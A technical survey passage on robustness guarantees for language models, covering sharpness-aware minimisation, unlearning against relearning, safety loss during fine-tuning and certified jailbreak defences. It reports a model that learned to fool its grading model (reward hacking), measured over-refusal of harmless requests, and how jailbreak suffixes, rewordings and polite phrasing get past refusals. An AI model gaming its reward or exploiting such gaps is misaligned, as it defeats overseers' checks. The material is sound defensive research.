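Companies that use a language model often train it further on their own data. This fine-tuning changes the weights, and it can weaken the model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. So it would be useful to have a guarantee against changes to the weights, as well as to inputs or rewards. The matching robust objective already exists. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights $w$ that solve

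$$\min_w\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and the adversary may change the weights by a total length of at most $\rho$. Researchers developed SAM to improve accuracy on new data. They call a minimum flat if the loss stays low around it and sharp if the loss rises quickly.

### Slope first, then curvature

For a small change, the loss rises by about $\delta\cdot\nabla L(w)$. The adversary does best by spending the full $\rho$ in the direction of the gradient, which gives

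$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta)\approx L(w)+\rho\|\nabla L(w)\|.$$

The algebra is the same as in the one-input model, with the penalty now on the slope with respect to the weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) derives the penalty this way and then differentiates it. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $v$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, the penalty's gradient is $\rho Hv$. SAM gets this term without computing $H$. It moves the weights uphill by $\rho$, takes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. To first order, that gradient is $\nabla L+\rho Hv$.

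At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the first-order penalty vanishes. The worst loss then depends on the curvature:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta)\approx L(w)+\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. As with small shifts of the data, neither formula gives a guarantee without a bound on its error.

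### The penalty hidden in the step size

Ordinary gradient descent has a weak preference of the same kind. Compare one step of size $\eta$ with gradient flow, the smooth downhill path, followed for time $\eta$. The gradient changes along the smooth path, which therefore ends near $w-\eta\nabla L+\frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L$. The step ends at $w-\eta\nabla L$. To make the smooth path end there too, one can add $c\|\nabla L\|^2$ to the loss. The slope of this term is $2cH\nabla L$, so it cancels the difference when $c=\eta/4$. Gradient descent on $L$ therefore behaves approximately like gradient flow on

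$$L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2.$$

This result is due to Barrett and Dherin (2021). For the loss $w^2/2$ and $\eta=0.1$, one gradient descent step multiplies $w$ by 0.9. Over a time $\eta$, gradient flow multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

Comparing slopes shows that the hidden penalty acts like SAM with $\rho=\eta\|\nabla L\|/2$, half the length of the current step. The protected radius therefore shrinks to zero as training converges.

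A finite step size also limits which minima training can settle in. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the distance from it along the sharpest direction by $1-\eta\lambda_{\max}$. That distance shrinks only if $\lambda_{\max}<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$ the limit is 20, which excludes many sharp minima. With $\eta=0.00002$, a common learning rate for fine-tuning, it is 100,000. (Fine-tuning usually uses Adam, for which the exact limit differs.)

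### One function, two curvatures

Suppose a network computes $w_1w_2x$, and the correct output for $x=1$ is 1. The loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. It is zero whenever $w_1w_2=1$, and its largest curvature at those points is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$.

| Weights | Function | Largest curvature | Worst loss within $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $x$ | 4 | 0.02 |
| (10, 0.1) | $x$ | about 200 | 1.00 |

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in flatness, so flatness isn't a property of behaviour. For example, if you multiply the weights and biases of one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the flatness can change but every output stays the same. Anyone who reports that a robust model is flat, or a fragile one sharp, therefore has to explain why the scale of the weights isn't responsible.

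*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) lists this sensitivity to rescaling among SAM's known drawbacks and mentions a variant that scales the allowed change to the size of each weight. If each weight in the example can change by up to 10% of its value, the worst loss is 0.044 for both networks.

The variant fixes the comparison, but it may be the wrong uncertainty set for fine-tuning. Adam tends to move large and small weights by similar amounts. Adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the first network's output by 10% and doubles the second's. So two models that behave identically can respond very differently to the same further training, and sharpness in the original scale may be informative about that difference.

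### What SAM does in deep networks

SAM finds the worst weight change only approximately. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, plotted the loss around the weights of an image classifier during training. The gradient SAM computes after its uphill step usually pointed closer to the worst nearby weights than the ordinary gradient did, but it was often inaccurate, and its accuracy varied widely during training. Taking several uphill steps could make it less accurate.

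The error can be large even with only two weights. Take the loss $\frac12(w_1^2+10w_2^2)$ at the weights $(1,0.01)$, and let the adversary move them a distance of 1. Moving along the ordinary gradient gives a loss of 2.05, and moving along SAM's gradient, computed after an uphill step of 0.5, gives 2.58. The true worst loss is 5.66, in a direction close to the second axis, whereas both gradients point mostly along the first. Chen and Zhou's alternative tests the loss in several directions within a plane and picks the worst. This improved accuracy in their experiments, but the worst loss found in a plane is only a lower bound on the worst loss across millions of dimensions.

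SAM also changes which solution training prefers, in ways you wouldn't expect from its worst-case objective. But *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) proves that for linear classifiers on separable data, SAM converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent, so it adds no robustness to input shifts in the limit.

With two layers the result can be worse. Their network multiplies two weights for each input, and their training set is the single example $(1,2)$ with label $+1$. Gradient descent ends up relying on the larger input. Suppose SAM instead limits the change to each weight separately, with $\rho=1$, and both layers start from $(1.5,0.5)$. By their theorem, the classifier stops using any input whose starting weights are below $\rho$, so it relies on the smaller input alone. A shift of length 1 then reaches the boundary, compared with 2 under gradient descent.

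For the usual form of SAM, which bounds the total length of the weight perturbation, the final direction does match gradient descent's if the loss reaches zero. Before that, the network can rely on the smaller inputs for a long time. Real training stops before reaching the final direction, so this earlier phase may matter more.

Training on human preferences brings another complication. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse a simplified version with fixed features. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies the model's error by about

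$$1-s(\lambda+\tilde\rho\lambda^2),$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled $\rho$ and $s$ is the step size, which is negative for rejected answers. With $\lambda=0.5$, $\tilde\rho=1$ and a step of 0.1, SAM shrinks the error on a preferred answer by a factor of 0.925 instead of 0.95. On a rejected answer it makes the error grow by 1.075 instead of 1.05. A negative $\rho$ would reduce that growth to 1.025.

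This growth matters because pushing down a rejected answer can move probability away from the preferred answer and toward whatever output was already most likely. A version that perturbs only the output layer improved DPO on three language models, so the gain on preferred answers may outweigh the harm. But flatter doesn't necessarily mean safer for every part of a training objective.

### From weights to inputs, actions and explanations

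Flatness in the weights can protect against input changes when the first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Shifting the input by $d$ has the same effect on that layer's output as adding the matrix $Wdx^\top/\|x\|^2$ to $W$. The added matrix has norm at most $\|W\|\|d\|/\|x\|$. So if the loss on this example stays below some level for every weight change of norm up to $\rho$, the same holds for every input shift of norm up to $\rho\|x\|/\|W\|$. With $\rho=0.01$, an input of norm 10 and a matrix of norm 2, this covers input shifts of norm up to 0.05.

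This argument does give a guarantee, but it needs a bound for each example separately. SAM doesn't quite provide that, because it lowers the average loss over many examples under one shared weight change.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour use a more elaborate link of this kind for explanations of image classifiers. An attribution map shows which pixels most affected a prediction, and an adversary can change the map drastically with an invisible change to the image. For maps based on gradients, this vulnerability depends on curvature with respect to the image. They prove that, up to approximation, training with a larger step size lowers the expected value of the largest such curvature.

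The theorem assumes that training is close to a stable solution, that the loss is smooth, and that a sum over the network's layers doesn't fall as the step size grows. Each layer's term in the sum compares the size of the layer's input with the layer's weights and the input's sensitivity to the image. Whether the sum falls depends on how training turns out, so someone has to check it for each network. In tests on two types of image classifier, larger step sizes gave more robust maps with little extra computation. An explicit curvature penalty gave the best accuracy but took about four times as long.

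The improvement often doesn't extend to maps based on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each piece of the input gets. Standard attention weights always add up to 1, and how far an attack can move them depends on how concentrated they can become. If two pieces start with equal weight and the layer can't go beyond a 60–40 split, an attack can move the weights by a distance of at most 0.14. If the layer can put all the weight on one piece, the maximum is 0.71. Larger step sizes increase the layer's internal weights and so allow more concentration, which makes the maps easier to manipulate. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by replacing standard attention, which most language models use, with a form whose weights need not add up to 1.

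*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) argues that a reinforcement learning policy is robust to changes in its actions if small changes to its weights have little effect on its reward. In a navigation task, an ordinary agent took the shortest path through a narrow gap, where a small disturbance would cause a collision. An agent trained with SAM kept further away from the obstacles.

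Their proposition is weaker than the title. Suppose the reward stays exactly constant for weight changes up to $E$. The proposition states that the policy withstands action changes up to a radius $\Delta$, where

$$\Delta\le\|J\|E+O(E^2)$$

and $J$ measures how the average action changes with the weights. This limits the radius from above, but a guarantee needs a limit from below. Suppose two weights control two parts of an action, and a unit change in the weights moves the first part by 1 and the second by 0.01. Then $\|J\|=1$, and with $E=1$ the formula allows a radius of about 1. But weight changes of that size move the second part by only 0.01, so flatness gives no information about larger disturbances to it. The smallest stretching factor of $J$ would give a usable bound, and in this example it is 0.01.

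Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) build on this argument in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They let the reward fall slightly within the ball instead of requiring it to stay constant. They reason that if the true reward changes gradually, a learned reward that jumps between two similar answers must be wrong about at least one of them. Training that avoids sharp peaks should then avoid some of the reward model's errors. Their bound divides by a radius for which they, too, give only an upper limit, so the bound can become arbitrarily loose. They also assume actions with normally distributed noise, and acknowledge that distance between two texts is hard to define. A flat region where the reward is consistently wrong would also satisfy the theory.

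The experiments are better than the proof. When a small model trained on mathematics problems learned to fool the language model grading it, the gradient norm rose as the true reward collapsed. A penalty on the gradient norm prevented the collapse and did better than a KL penalty across the tasks tested.

### Relearning removed knowledge

Fan and colleagues test whether SAM can protect unlearning from deliberate fine-tuning. Unlearning trains a language model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest, but an attacker can often undo it by fine-tuning on a few of the removed examples. They apply SAM to the part of the loss that measures forgetting, to train the model to withstand the small weight change that would best restore the knowledge.

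They used a 7-billion-parameter model and a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. The table gives the share of questions answered wrongly, so higher is better for the defender:

| Relearning | Ordinary unlearning | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 examples, one pass | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 20 examples, three passes | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 60 examples, one pass | 0.37 | 0.45 |

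SAM clearly slows relearning but doesn't stop it, and 60 examples still recover much of what the model had lost. It also lowers accuracy on general knowledge from 0.44 to 0.42. Adding random noise to the weights during unlearning, instead of the worst-case change, gave 0.65 after 20 examples, so a large part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the worst case. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01. A value of 0.001 helped little, and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. SAM also made the unlearned model more resistant to altered prompts, although SAM's uncertainty set doesn't include changes to prompts.

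### Refusal after further fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model aren't attacking it, and they want it to keep refusing what it refused before. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) study how much the training objective affects whether it does. They fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks and then measured how often five standard methods of getting around refusals succeeded.

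With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the objectives gave similar results. With 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, models trained with SFT and DPO became more vulnerable, while ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference for some answers over others, did best. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, attacks on the ORPO model succeeded 8.7% of the time, but it solved only 60.0% of the test problems. With inoculation prompting, which inserts explicit requests for bad behaviour into some training prompts, attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time and the model solved 73.5% of the problems. The ORPO and DPO data included unsafe answers as the rejected ones, which provided safety information that the SFT data lacked, though DPO hardly benefited from it.

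The paper's averages don't support its further claim that a KL penalty towards the original model limits vulnerability. Averaged over all attacks and training lengths on the mathematics task, the attack success rate was 11.5% with the KL penalty, the highest of the six objectives, compared with 8.5% with SFT and 6.8% with ORPO. On the other three tasks, the differences between objectives were within the margin of error. The KL penalty did prevent measurable drift on personality questions about traits such as narcissism.

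The poor result on refusals has two likely causes. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, so a divergence of 10 added only 0.01 to the loss. The penalty also compared the two models on the mathematics prompts, where refusals hardly ever occur.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, aim the KL penalty more precisely. Their method, PACT, compares an aligned model with its unaligned predecessor and picks the 50 tokens whose probability on harmful requests rose most, such as "I" and "cannot". During fine-tuning, it ties the probabilities of these tokens to those of the aligned model. In the main tests, a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Adding the parts of the method one at a time gave these rates of harmful answers on one benchmark:

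| Training on news classification | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 95.0% |
| KL penalty on all tokens | 73.0% |
| KL penalty on the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% |
| More weight on the most important of them | 51.5% |
| Corrected reference | 10.5% |
| Correction that fades later in the answer | 13.5% |

Correcting the reference produced the largest gain, while choosing the right tokens made a modest difference. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the aligned model is conditioned on the beginning of that answer and becomes less likely to refuse, so matching its predictions gives poor protection. PACT corrects this by mixing in predictions the aligned model makes without the user's prompt. The corrected reference might work nearly as well with a penalty on all tokens, but the table doesn't include that combination. With no harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning on this task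 raised the rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%.

Other tasks reduce safety more, especially when a model is trained on several in sequence. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions, in different orders. Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 10.4% when science questions came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. A guarantee for one round of fine-tuning therefore has to take the earlier rounds into account.

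They then mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 examples and compared two ways of training on the safety examples. Supervised replay trains the model to imitate supplied refusals and helpful answers. Distillation trains the model to keep its outputs on those examples close to the original model's, much like a KL penalty on relevant prompts. The table shows averages over three task orders. The second figure in each cell is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

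| Training | Mistral: harmful answers / wrong refusals | Llama: harmful answers / wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% / 13.0% | 5.8% / 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% / 3.9% | 38.3% / 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% / 66.4% | 1.2% / 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% / 18.1% | 4.9% / 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% / 60.5% | 1.4% / 72.3% |

Distillation kept both models close to where they started, as a penalty towards a reference should. Llama therefore still gave few harmful answers, but Mistral still gave many. Supervised replay made Mistral far safer than the original but also made it refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks barely differed between methods, so a company that checked only those scores would miss the changes in harmful answers and refusals.

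The models' internals did not predict safety any better. Earlier work had found a direction in a model's internal activity that largely controls refusal. Distillation left this direction almost unchanged in Mistral (cosine similarity to the original of 0.976). Supervised replay changed it more (0.718), yet produced a model that gave far fewer harmful answers than the distilled one.

### Fine-tuning leaves the ball

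None of these fine-tuning studies reports how far the weights moved, but we can estimate it roughly from Wang and colleagues' training settings. They used low-rank adapters, small added matrices that train while the original weights stay fixed, with Adam at a learning rate of 0.00003. Early in training, Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step. If the adapters have 4 million weights, a single step has a length of about $0.00003\times\sqrt{4{,}000{,}000}=0.06$, which is six times the $\rho$ of 0.01 that worked best for Fan and colleagues.

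The full run takes 7,500 steps. The total distance would be about 5 if the steps' directions were unrelated, and 450 if they all pointed the same way. The true distance is probably between these, or 500 to 45,000 times $\rho$. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because a decaying learning rate would lower these numbers and the adapters' weights are multiplied together before they are applied to the model. Updating all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.00001 gives a first step of about 0.8.

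So even if SAM found the exact worst case, its guarantee at $\rho=0.01$ would usually stop applying within the first step. The curvature term grows with the square of the distance, so the guarantee can't be extended in proportion to distance. If the largest curvature is 1 and stays the same all the way, the loss can rise by 0.00005 at a distance of 0.01 and by 12.5 at a distance of 5. Fan and colleagues' analysis doesn't bound the curvature that far out. They did measure resistance to relearning, but it must come from some wider effect of SAM on the model.

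Limiting how much a model's outputs change can give a guarantee however far its weights move, and rescaling the layers doesn't affect this limit. Suppose the original model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, and the KL divergence of the new model from the original on that request is at most 0.1. The new model must then refuse at least about 92% of the time. But this bound applies to each request separately, and the average divergence can be low even when the divergence on a few requests is high.

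## Refusal of harmful requests when the prompt is altered

Most people who want a refused answer can't change the model's weights, but they can rewrite the prompt. A guarantee that the model will still refuse needs an uncertainty set containing the rewordings they might try. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, so the set could be a ball around those numbers, an approach taken from image classification. The set could also contain every prompt that differs from the original by at most a fixed number of tokens or characters. Ideally, it would contain every prompt with the same meaning.

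| Limit on the rewording | Is there a theorem? | What the set leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | Yes, for prompts of a fixed length | Probably most replacements of a whole word |
| Number of tokens or characters replaced | Yes, for a detector of harmful requests | Insertions, deletions, rewritten sentences |
| Sameness of meaning | Only for special cases such as synonym replacement | – |

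Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, mention the synonym results among earlier certificates. Those results don't cover ordinary rephrasing. "Tell me how to do this" and "Could you please explain how to do this?" ask for the same thing, but they differ in length and in most of their opening words. Replacing one or two tokens can also make a harmful request harmless, in which case the model should not refuse it. A limit on the number of changed tokens can therefore exclude rephrasings of a harmful request and include harmless requests.

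### Noise in training

The theorems for embeddings and tokens rely on random noise, and it matters when the noise comes in. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens when training adds small random noise to a network's inputs. If the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every input, then for a network $f$ and target $t$ the training objective is equivalent to

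$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-t)^2\big]+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2\big],$$

up to terms that shrink faster than $\sigma^2$. Expanding $f(x+\xi)$ also produces a term with second derivatives, multiplied by $f(x)-t$. Bishop shows that this term drops out near the minimum, because the best network predicts the average target for each input and the differences cancel.

For squared error, this penalty doesn't vanish when the network fits its data perfectly, because it depends on the slope of the network, not the slope of the loss. Refusing is more like classification, where Bishop's penalty for a predicted probability $p$ is, up to a constant, $p(1-p)$ times the squared slope of the score that produces $p$. Like the gradient penalty on the logistic loss, this almost vanishes once the classifier is confident.

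Even where the penalty is strong, it protects only on average, as in the one-input model. With 10,000 inputs and $\sigma=0.01$, the noise has a length of about 1. It typically changes the output by a hundredth of the slope, because most of it points in directions that don't affect the output. An adversary who chooses the direction can change the output by the full slope with a shift of the same length.

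### Noise at use

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get a certificate by adding noise when the classifier is in use. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that an ordinary classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the input. Suppose there are two classes, and the ordinary classifier gives class A to at least a fraction $p>\tfrac12$ of the copies. The smoothed classifier then returns A after every shift shorter than

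$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $p=0.9$ it equals 1.28, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ gives a radius of 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. Shifting the input moves the cloud, and the old and new clouds overlap. We know only that 90% of the old cloud gets class A. In the worst case, the other 10% lies in the direction of the shift, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to it. That boundary is $1.28\sigma$ from the input. A shift of $1.28\sigma$ puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary, where the vote is tied, and any shorter shift leaves A in the majority.

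The proof assumes nothing about the network. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible without further information. They point to later work showing that, for any network, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. Smoothing therefore avoids the loose layer-by-layer bounds on deep networks.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the user has to estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get class A, we can be 99% confident that $p$ is at least 0.995, which gives a radius of $2.6\sigma$. If the user tests only ten copies and all agree, the radius at the same confidence is $0.33\sigma$. Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ was right on 67% of images and certifiably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With $\sigma=1$, it was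 right on 44% and certifiably right within a radius of 3 on 12%. Training with noise helps because it raises $p$, but the guarantee comes from the vote over noisy copies.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to the embeddings of the user's text. The model chooses each of the first 20 tokens of its answer by a vote across ten noisy copies, since an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. For the chat model Vicuna-13B, the success rate fell from 94% to 2% for attacks that append optimised nonsense, and from 84% to 30% for attacks that rephrase the request in natural language. The share of test instructions that the model followed also fell, from 47% to 27.5%.

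These measurements don't certify robustness. The noise in those tests only rescaled each embedding, and noise along one direction can't certify anything about shifts in other directions. With isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions, Cohen and colleagues' theorem could apply to a single yes-or-no decision, but ten noisy copies would certify only a tiny radius.

### Voting over altered prompts

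*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies the same idea to characters. The defence makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly replaces a fixed share of the characters in each, and collects the model's answer to every copy. A judge, which is a separate program, labels each answer as harmful or safe, and the system returns an answer from the majority. If each copy independently has probability $\alpha$ of a safe answer, the vote is safe with probability

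$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom Nt\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With $N=11$ and $\alpha=0.8$, this is about 0.988. With $\alpha=0.4$ it is only 0.25, because voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely.

The value of $\alpha$ comes from an assumption about the attack. The certificate covers attacks that append a string of characters, a suffix, to a harmful request, and it assumes that the attack fails as soon as $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. Then $\alpha$ is the chance that the random replacements hit the suffix at least $k$ times. Take a prompt of 240 characters, of which 100 are the suffix, and replace 24 characters in each copy. Ignoring replacements that happen to restore the original character, the formula gives:

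| Changes that break the attack ($k$) | Chance that one copy is safe | Chance that a vote of 11 is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | above 0.999999 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

If an attacker finds a suffix that tolerates 11 character changes instead of 5, the attack goes from almost certain to fail to almost certain to succeed. Cohen and colleagues start from an unaltered input and bound the effect of any small change to it. The SmoothLLM certificate starts from the attack and assumes that it is fragile, so it has no uncertainty set of prompts around a request. That assumption may fail for a persuasive rewording with no suffix, which may still work after many typing errors.

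Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it fails. Attack success falls gradually as more characters change. For Llama 2 with random replacements, they fitted the curve $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$. This curve levels off at 1.3%, so it has no value of $k$ that satisfies the strict assumption.

Under their weaker assumption, an attack succeeds on a copy with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. This multiplies the lower bound on $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. In their worked case, an organisation wants 95% of attacks to fail and accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$. The curve then gives $k=6$, and with the prompt lengths above, $\alpha$ is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies, though three are enough by the formula.

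However, the theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to hold for the particular suffix used in the attack, while the measured curve averages over many suffixes. Suppose that after six changes 95% of suffixes never work and 5% always do. The average success rate is 5%, as required, but adding more copies doesn't stop the suffixes that always work, so the defence's success rate can't exceed 95%. The threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the random copies.

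### Repairing the copies first

Random typing errors make prompts harder to understand, including harmless ones. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, therefore repair each altered copy before the model answers it, for example by correcting the spelling, summarising or paraphrasing. Their theorem applies to any vote of this kind. To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, it is enough that

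$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With ten copies and $\delta=0.05$, the bound requires a single copy to be safe at least 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but for $N=11$ and $\alpha=0.8$ it guarantees a probability of only 0.86, while the exact probability is 0.988.

The theorem gives no certified radius, and it doesn't show that $\alpha$ is large enough for any real prompt. Lin and colleagues try to fill this gap by assuming that $\alpha$ rises by at least $L$ per unit of alteration. They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is a maximum rate of change and $L$ is a minimum. Nothing in the model's training guarantees such a minimum.

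The measured results are good, at least for nonsense suffixes. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Vicuna-7B, along with accuracy on a test of following instructions:

| Defence | Nonsense suffixes | Rewriting by another model | Combined strategies | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 98 | 80 | 38 |
| SmoothLLM | 9 | 52 | 52 | 20 |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0 | 20 | 38 | 37 |

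When the rewriting attack could adapt to the defence, it succeeded 22% of the time against disrupt-and-rectify and 60% against SmoothLLM. More copies probably wouldn't help much against the attacks that still succeed, since most copies of those prompts presumably already get a harmful answer. Each copy also adds time. In one test, ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for the undefended model.

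### Certificates counted in tokens

Chen and colleagues certify a radius for a separate detector that reads the request and scores how harmful it is. They also describe how one could certify the language model's own output, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

One version of their method hides each token with probability $\beta$ and averages the detector's score over many such copies. If the average is $p$ for the original request, then after an attacker replaces any $d$ tokens it is at least

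$$p-(1-\beta^d).$$

With probability $\beta^d$, the masks hide all $d$ replaced tokens. The detector then receives the same input for the original and the altered request, so the score is the same. In every other case, the proof assumes the worst possible score, zero. A second version replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them, and gives nearly the same bound for the same $p$ when the vocabulary is large.

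The bound falls quickly. Even with $p=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it guarantees a score of only 0.01 after two replacements and 0.0001 after four. Chen and colleagues can still certify such cases because the detector flags a request when its average score exceeds 0.000046. In effect, one harmful-looking copy in about 22,000 is enough. They tested each method on 50 harmful requests:

| Detector built on | Average radius, hidden tokens | Average radius, random tokens |
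|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The radius can't be much larger than 2 without the detector flagging harmless text. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens must be changed to remove the harmful meaning of each request. The radius within which the meaning is sure to survive averaged 2.12. So for short requests, the certified radius is already close to the largest that a limit on token replacements allows, and going further would require a different uncertainty set.

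They also studied attacks on the end of a prompt, leaving the first ten tokens unchanged and applying the noise to the rest of the request and to some added padding. The average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.41 tokens with random replacements and 6.57 with hidden tokens, at $\beta=0.25$. This counts replacements within the padded region, so it doesn't certify against an added suffix of six tokens. The settings also limit these radii. Under the formula, a perfect detector with hidden tokens could reach at most 7 at $\beta=0.25$ and 4 at $\beta=0.1$ at this threshold. The measured average at $\beta=0.1$ was 3.87.

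The main weakness is the low threshold. In six configurations without the fixed opening, raising it to 0.1 or 0.5 cut the average radius to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but they caution that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. Applying such a low threshold would also take a lot of computation. They used a million copies per request for certification, and a system that checked ten copies would detect a score of 0.0001 about once in a thousand requests.

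Lin and colleagues compare their own method with erase-and-check, an earlier defence with a guarantee against added tokens. It erases tokens from the prompt and runs a detector on what remains. If an attacker has added no more tokens than the method can erase, one of the shortened prompts is the original request, so a detector that flags the original also catches the altered version. The guarantee doesn't cover rewording. In their tests on Vicuna-7B, erase-and-check stopped every nonsense suffix, but 37% of the attacks that combined several strategies still succeeded. It also reduced the share of instructions the model followed from 38% to 19%.

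### Training the model against attacks

Adversarial training aims to train the model's weights to resist altered prompts. For refusals, the adversary looks for the change to a harmful prompt that makes a harmful answer most likely, and training then raises the probability that the model refuses the changed prompt. As with images, the search is approximate, so a model that resists the changes it finds has no guaranteed limit on the probability of a harmful answer under the worst change.

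Chen and colleagues tested a defence that tunes a protective prompt against attacks. The three defended models refused 82% to 100% of the time when the attacker had optimised against the undefended model, but at most 2% of the time when the attacker could optimise against the whole defended system. Models with randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of the time under the stronger attack, but Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness mostly hampered the attacker's search.

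Early adversarial training for refusals searched over tokens, which is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) instead perturbs each token's embedding within a small ball, using ten gradient steps. This took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains on a pool of token-based attacks and keeps regenerating some of them. One version of the method also includes an implicit KL penalty towards the original model, to stop the trained model from refusing everything.

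The resistance extended to attacks made of real tokens. With the KL version, three attacks that had succeeded 12.5% to 40% of the time against the small model Phi-3-mini no longer succeeded at all. Each attack was tested on only 40 prompts, so its true success rate could be as high as 7%. On Mistral-7B, a rewriting attack still succeeded 77.5% of the time against the version without the KL penalty.

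No theorem explains the transfer from embeddings to tokens. The balls had a radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so a ball this small is unlikely to contain another token. Xhonneux and colleagues do report a correlation of 0.99 between losses under the two kinds of attack, but the accompanying p-value implies that they computed it from only four models.

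They also found that a refusal can depend on the grammar of a request. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful examples in its training were also commands, but it answered harmful requests that began with "Could you please". It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, while the same base model trained with embedding attacks and ordinary conversations answered 97.5%. R2D2's training on suffixes had not covered polite rewording, which is about the simplest change that keeps a request's meaning.

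Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed one run of R2D2 on Mistral-7B. They tested saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, both with a fixed set of attacks and with attacks regenerated for each checkpoint:

| Training step | Success of fixed attacks | Success of regenerated attacks | Safe prompts refused | Clearly helpful answers |
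|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.035 | 0.415 | 0.664 | 0.150 |
| 500 | 0.250 | 0.613 | 0.228 | 0.250 |

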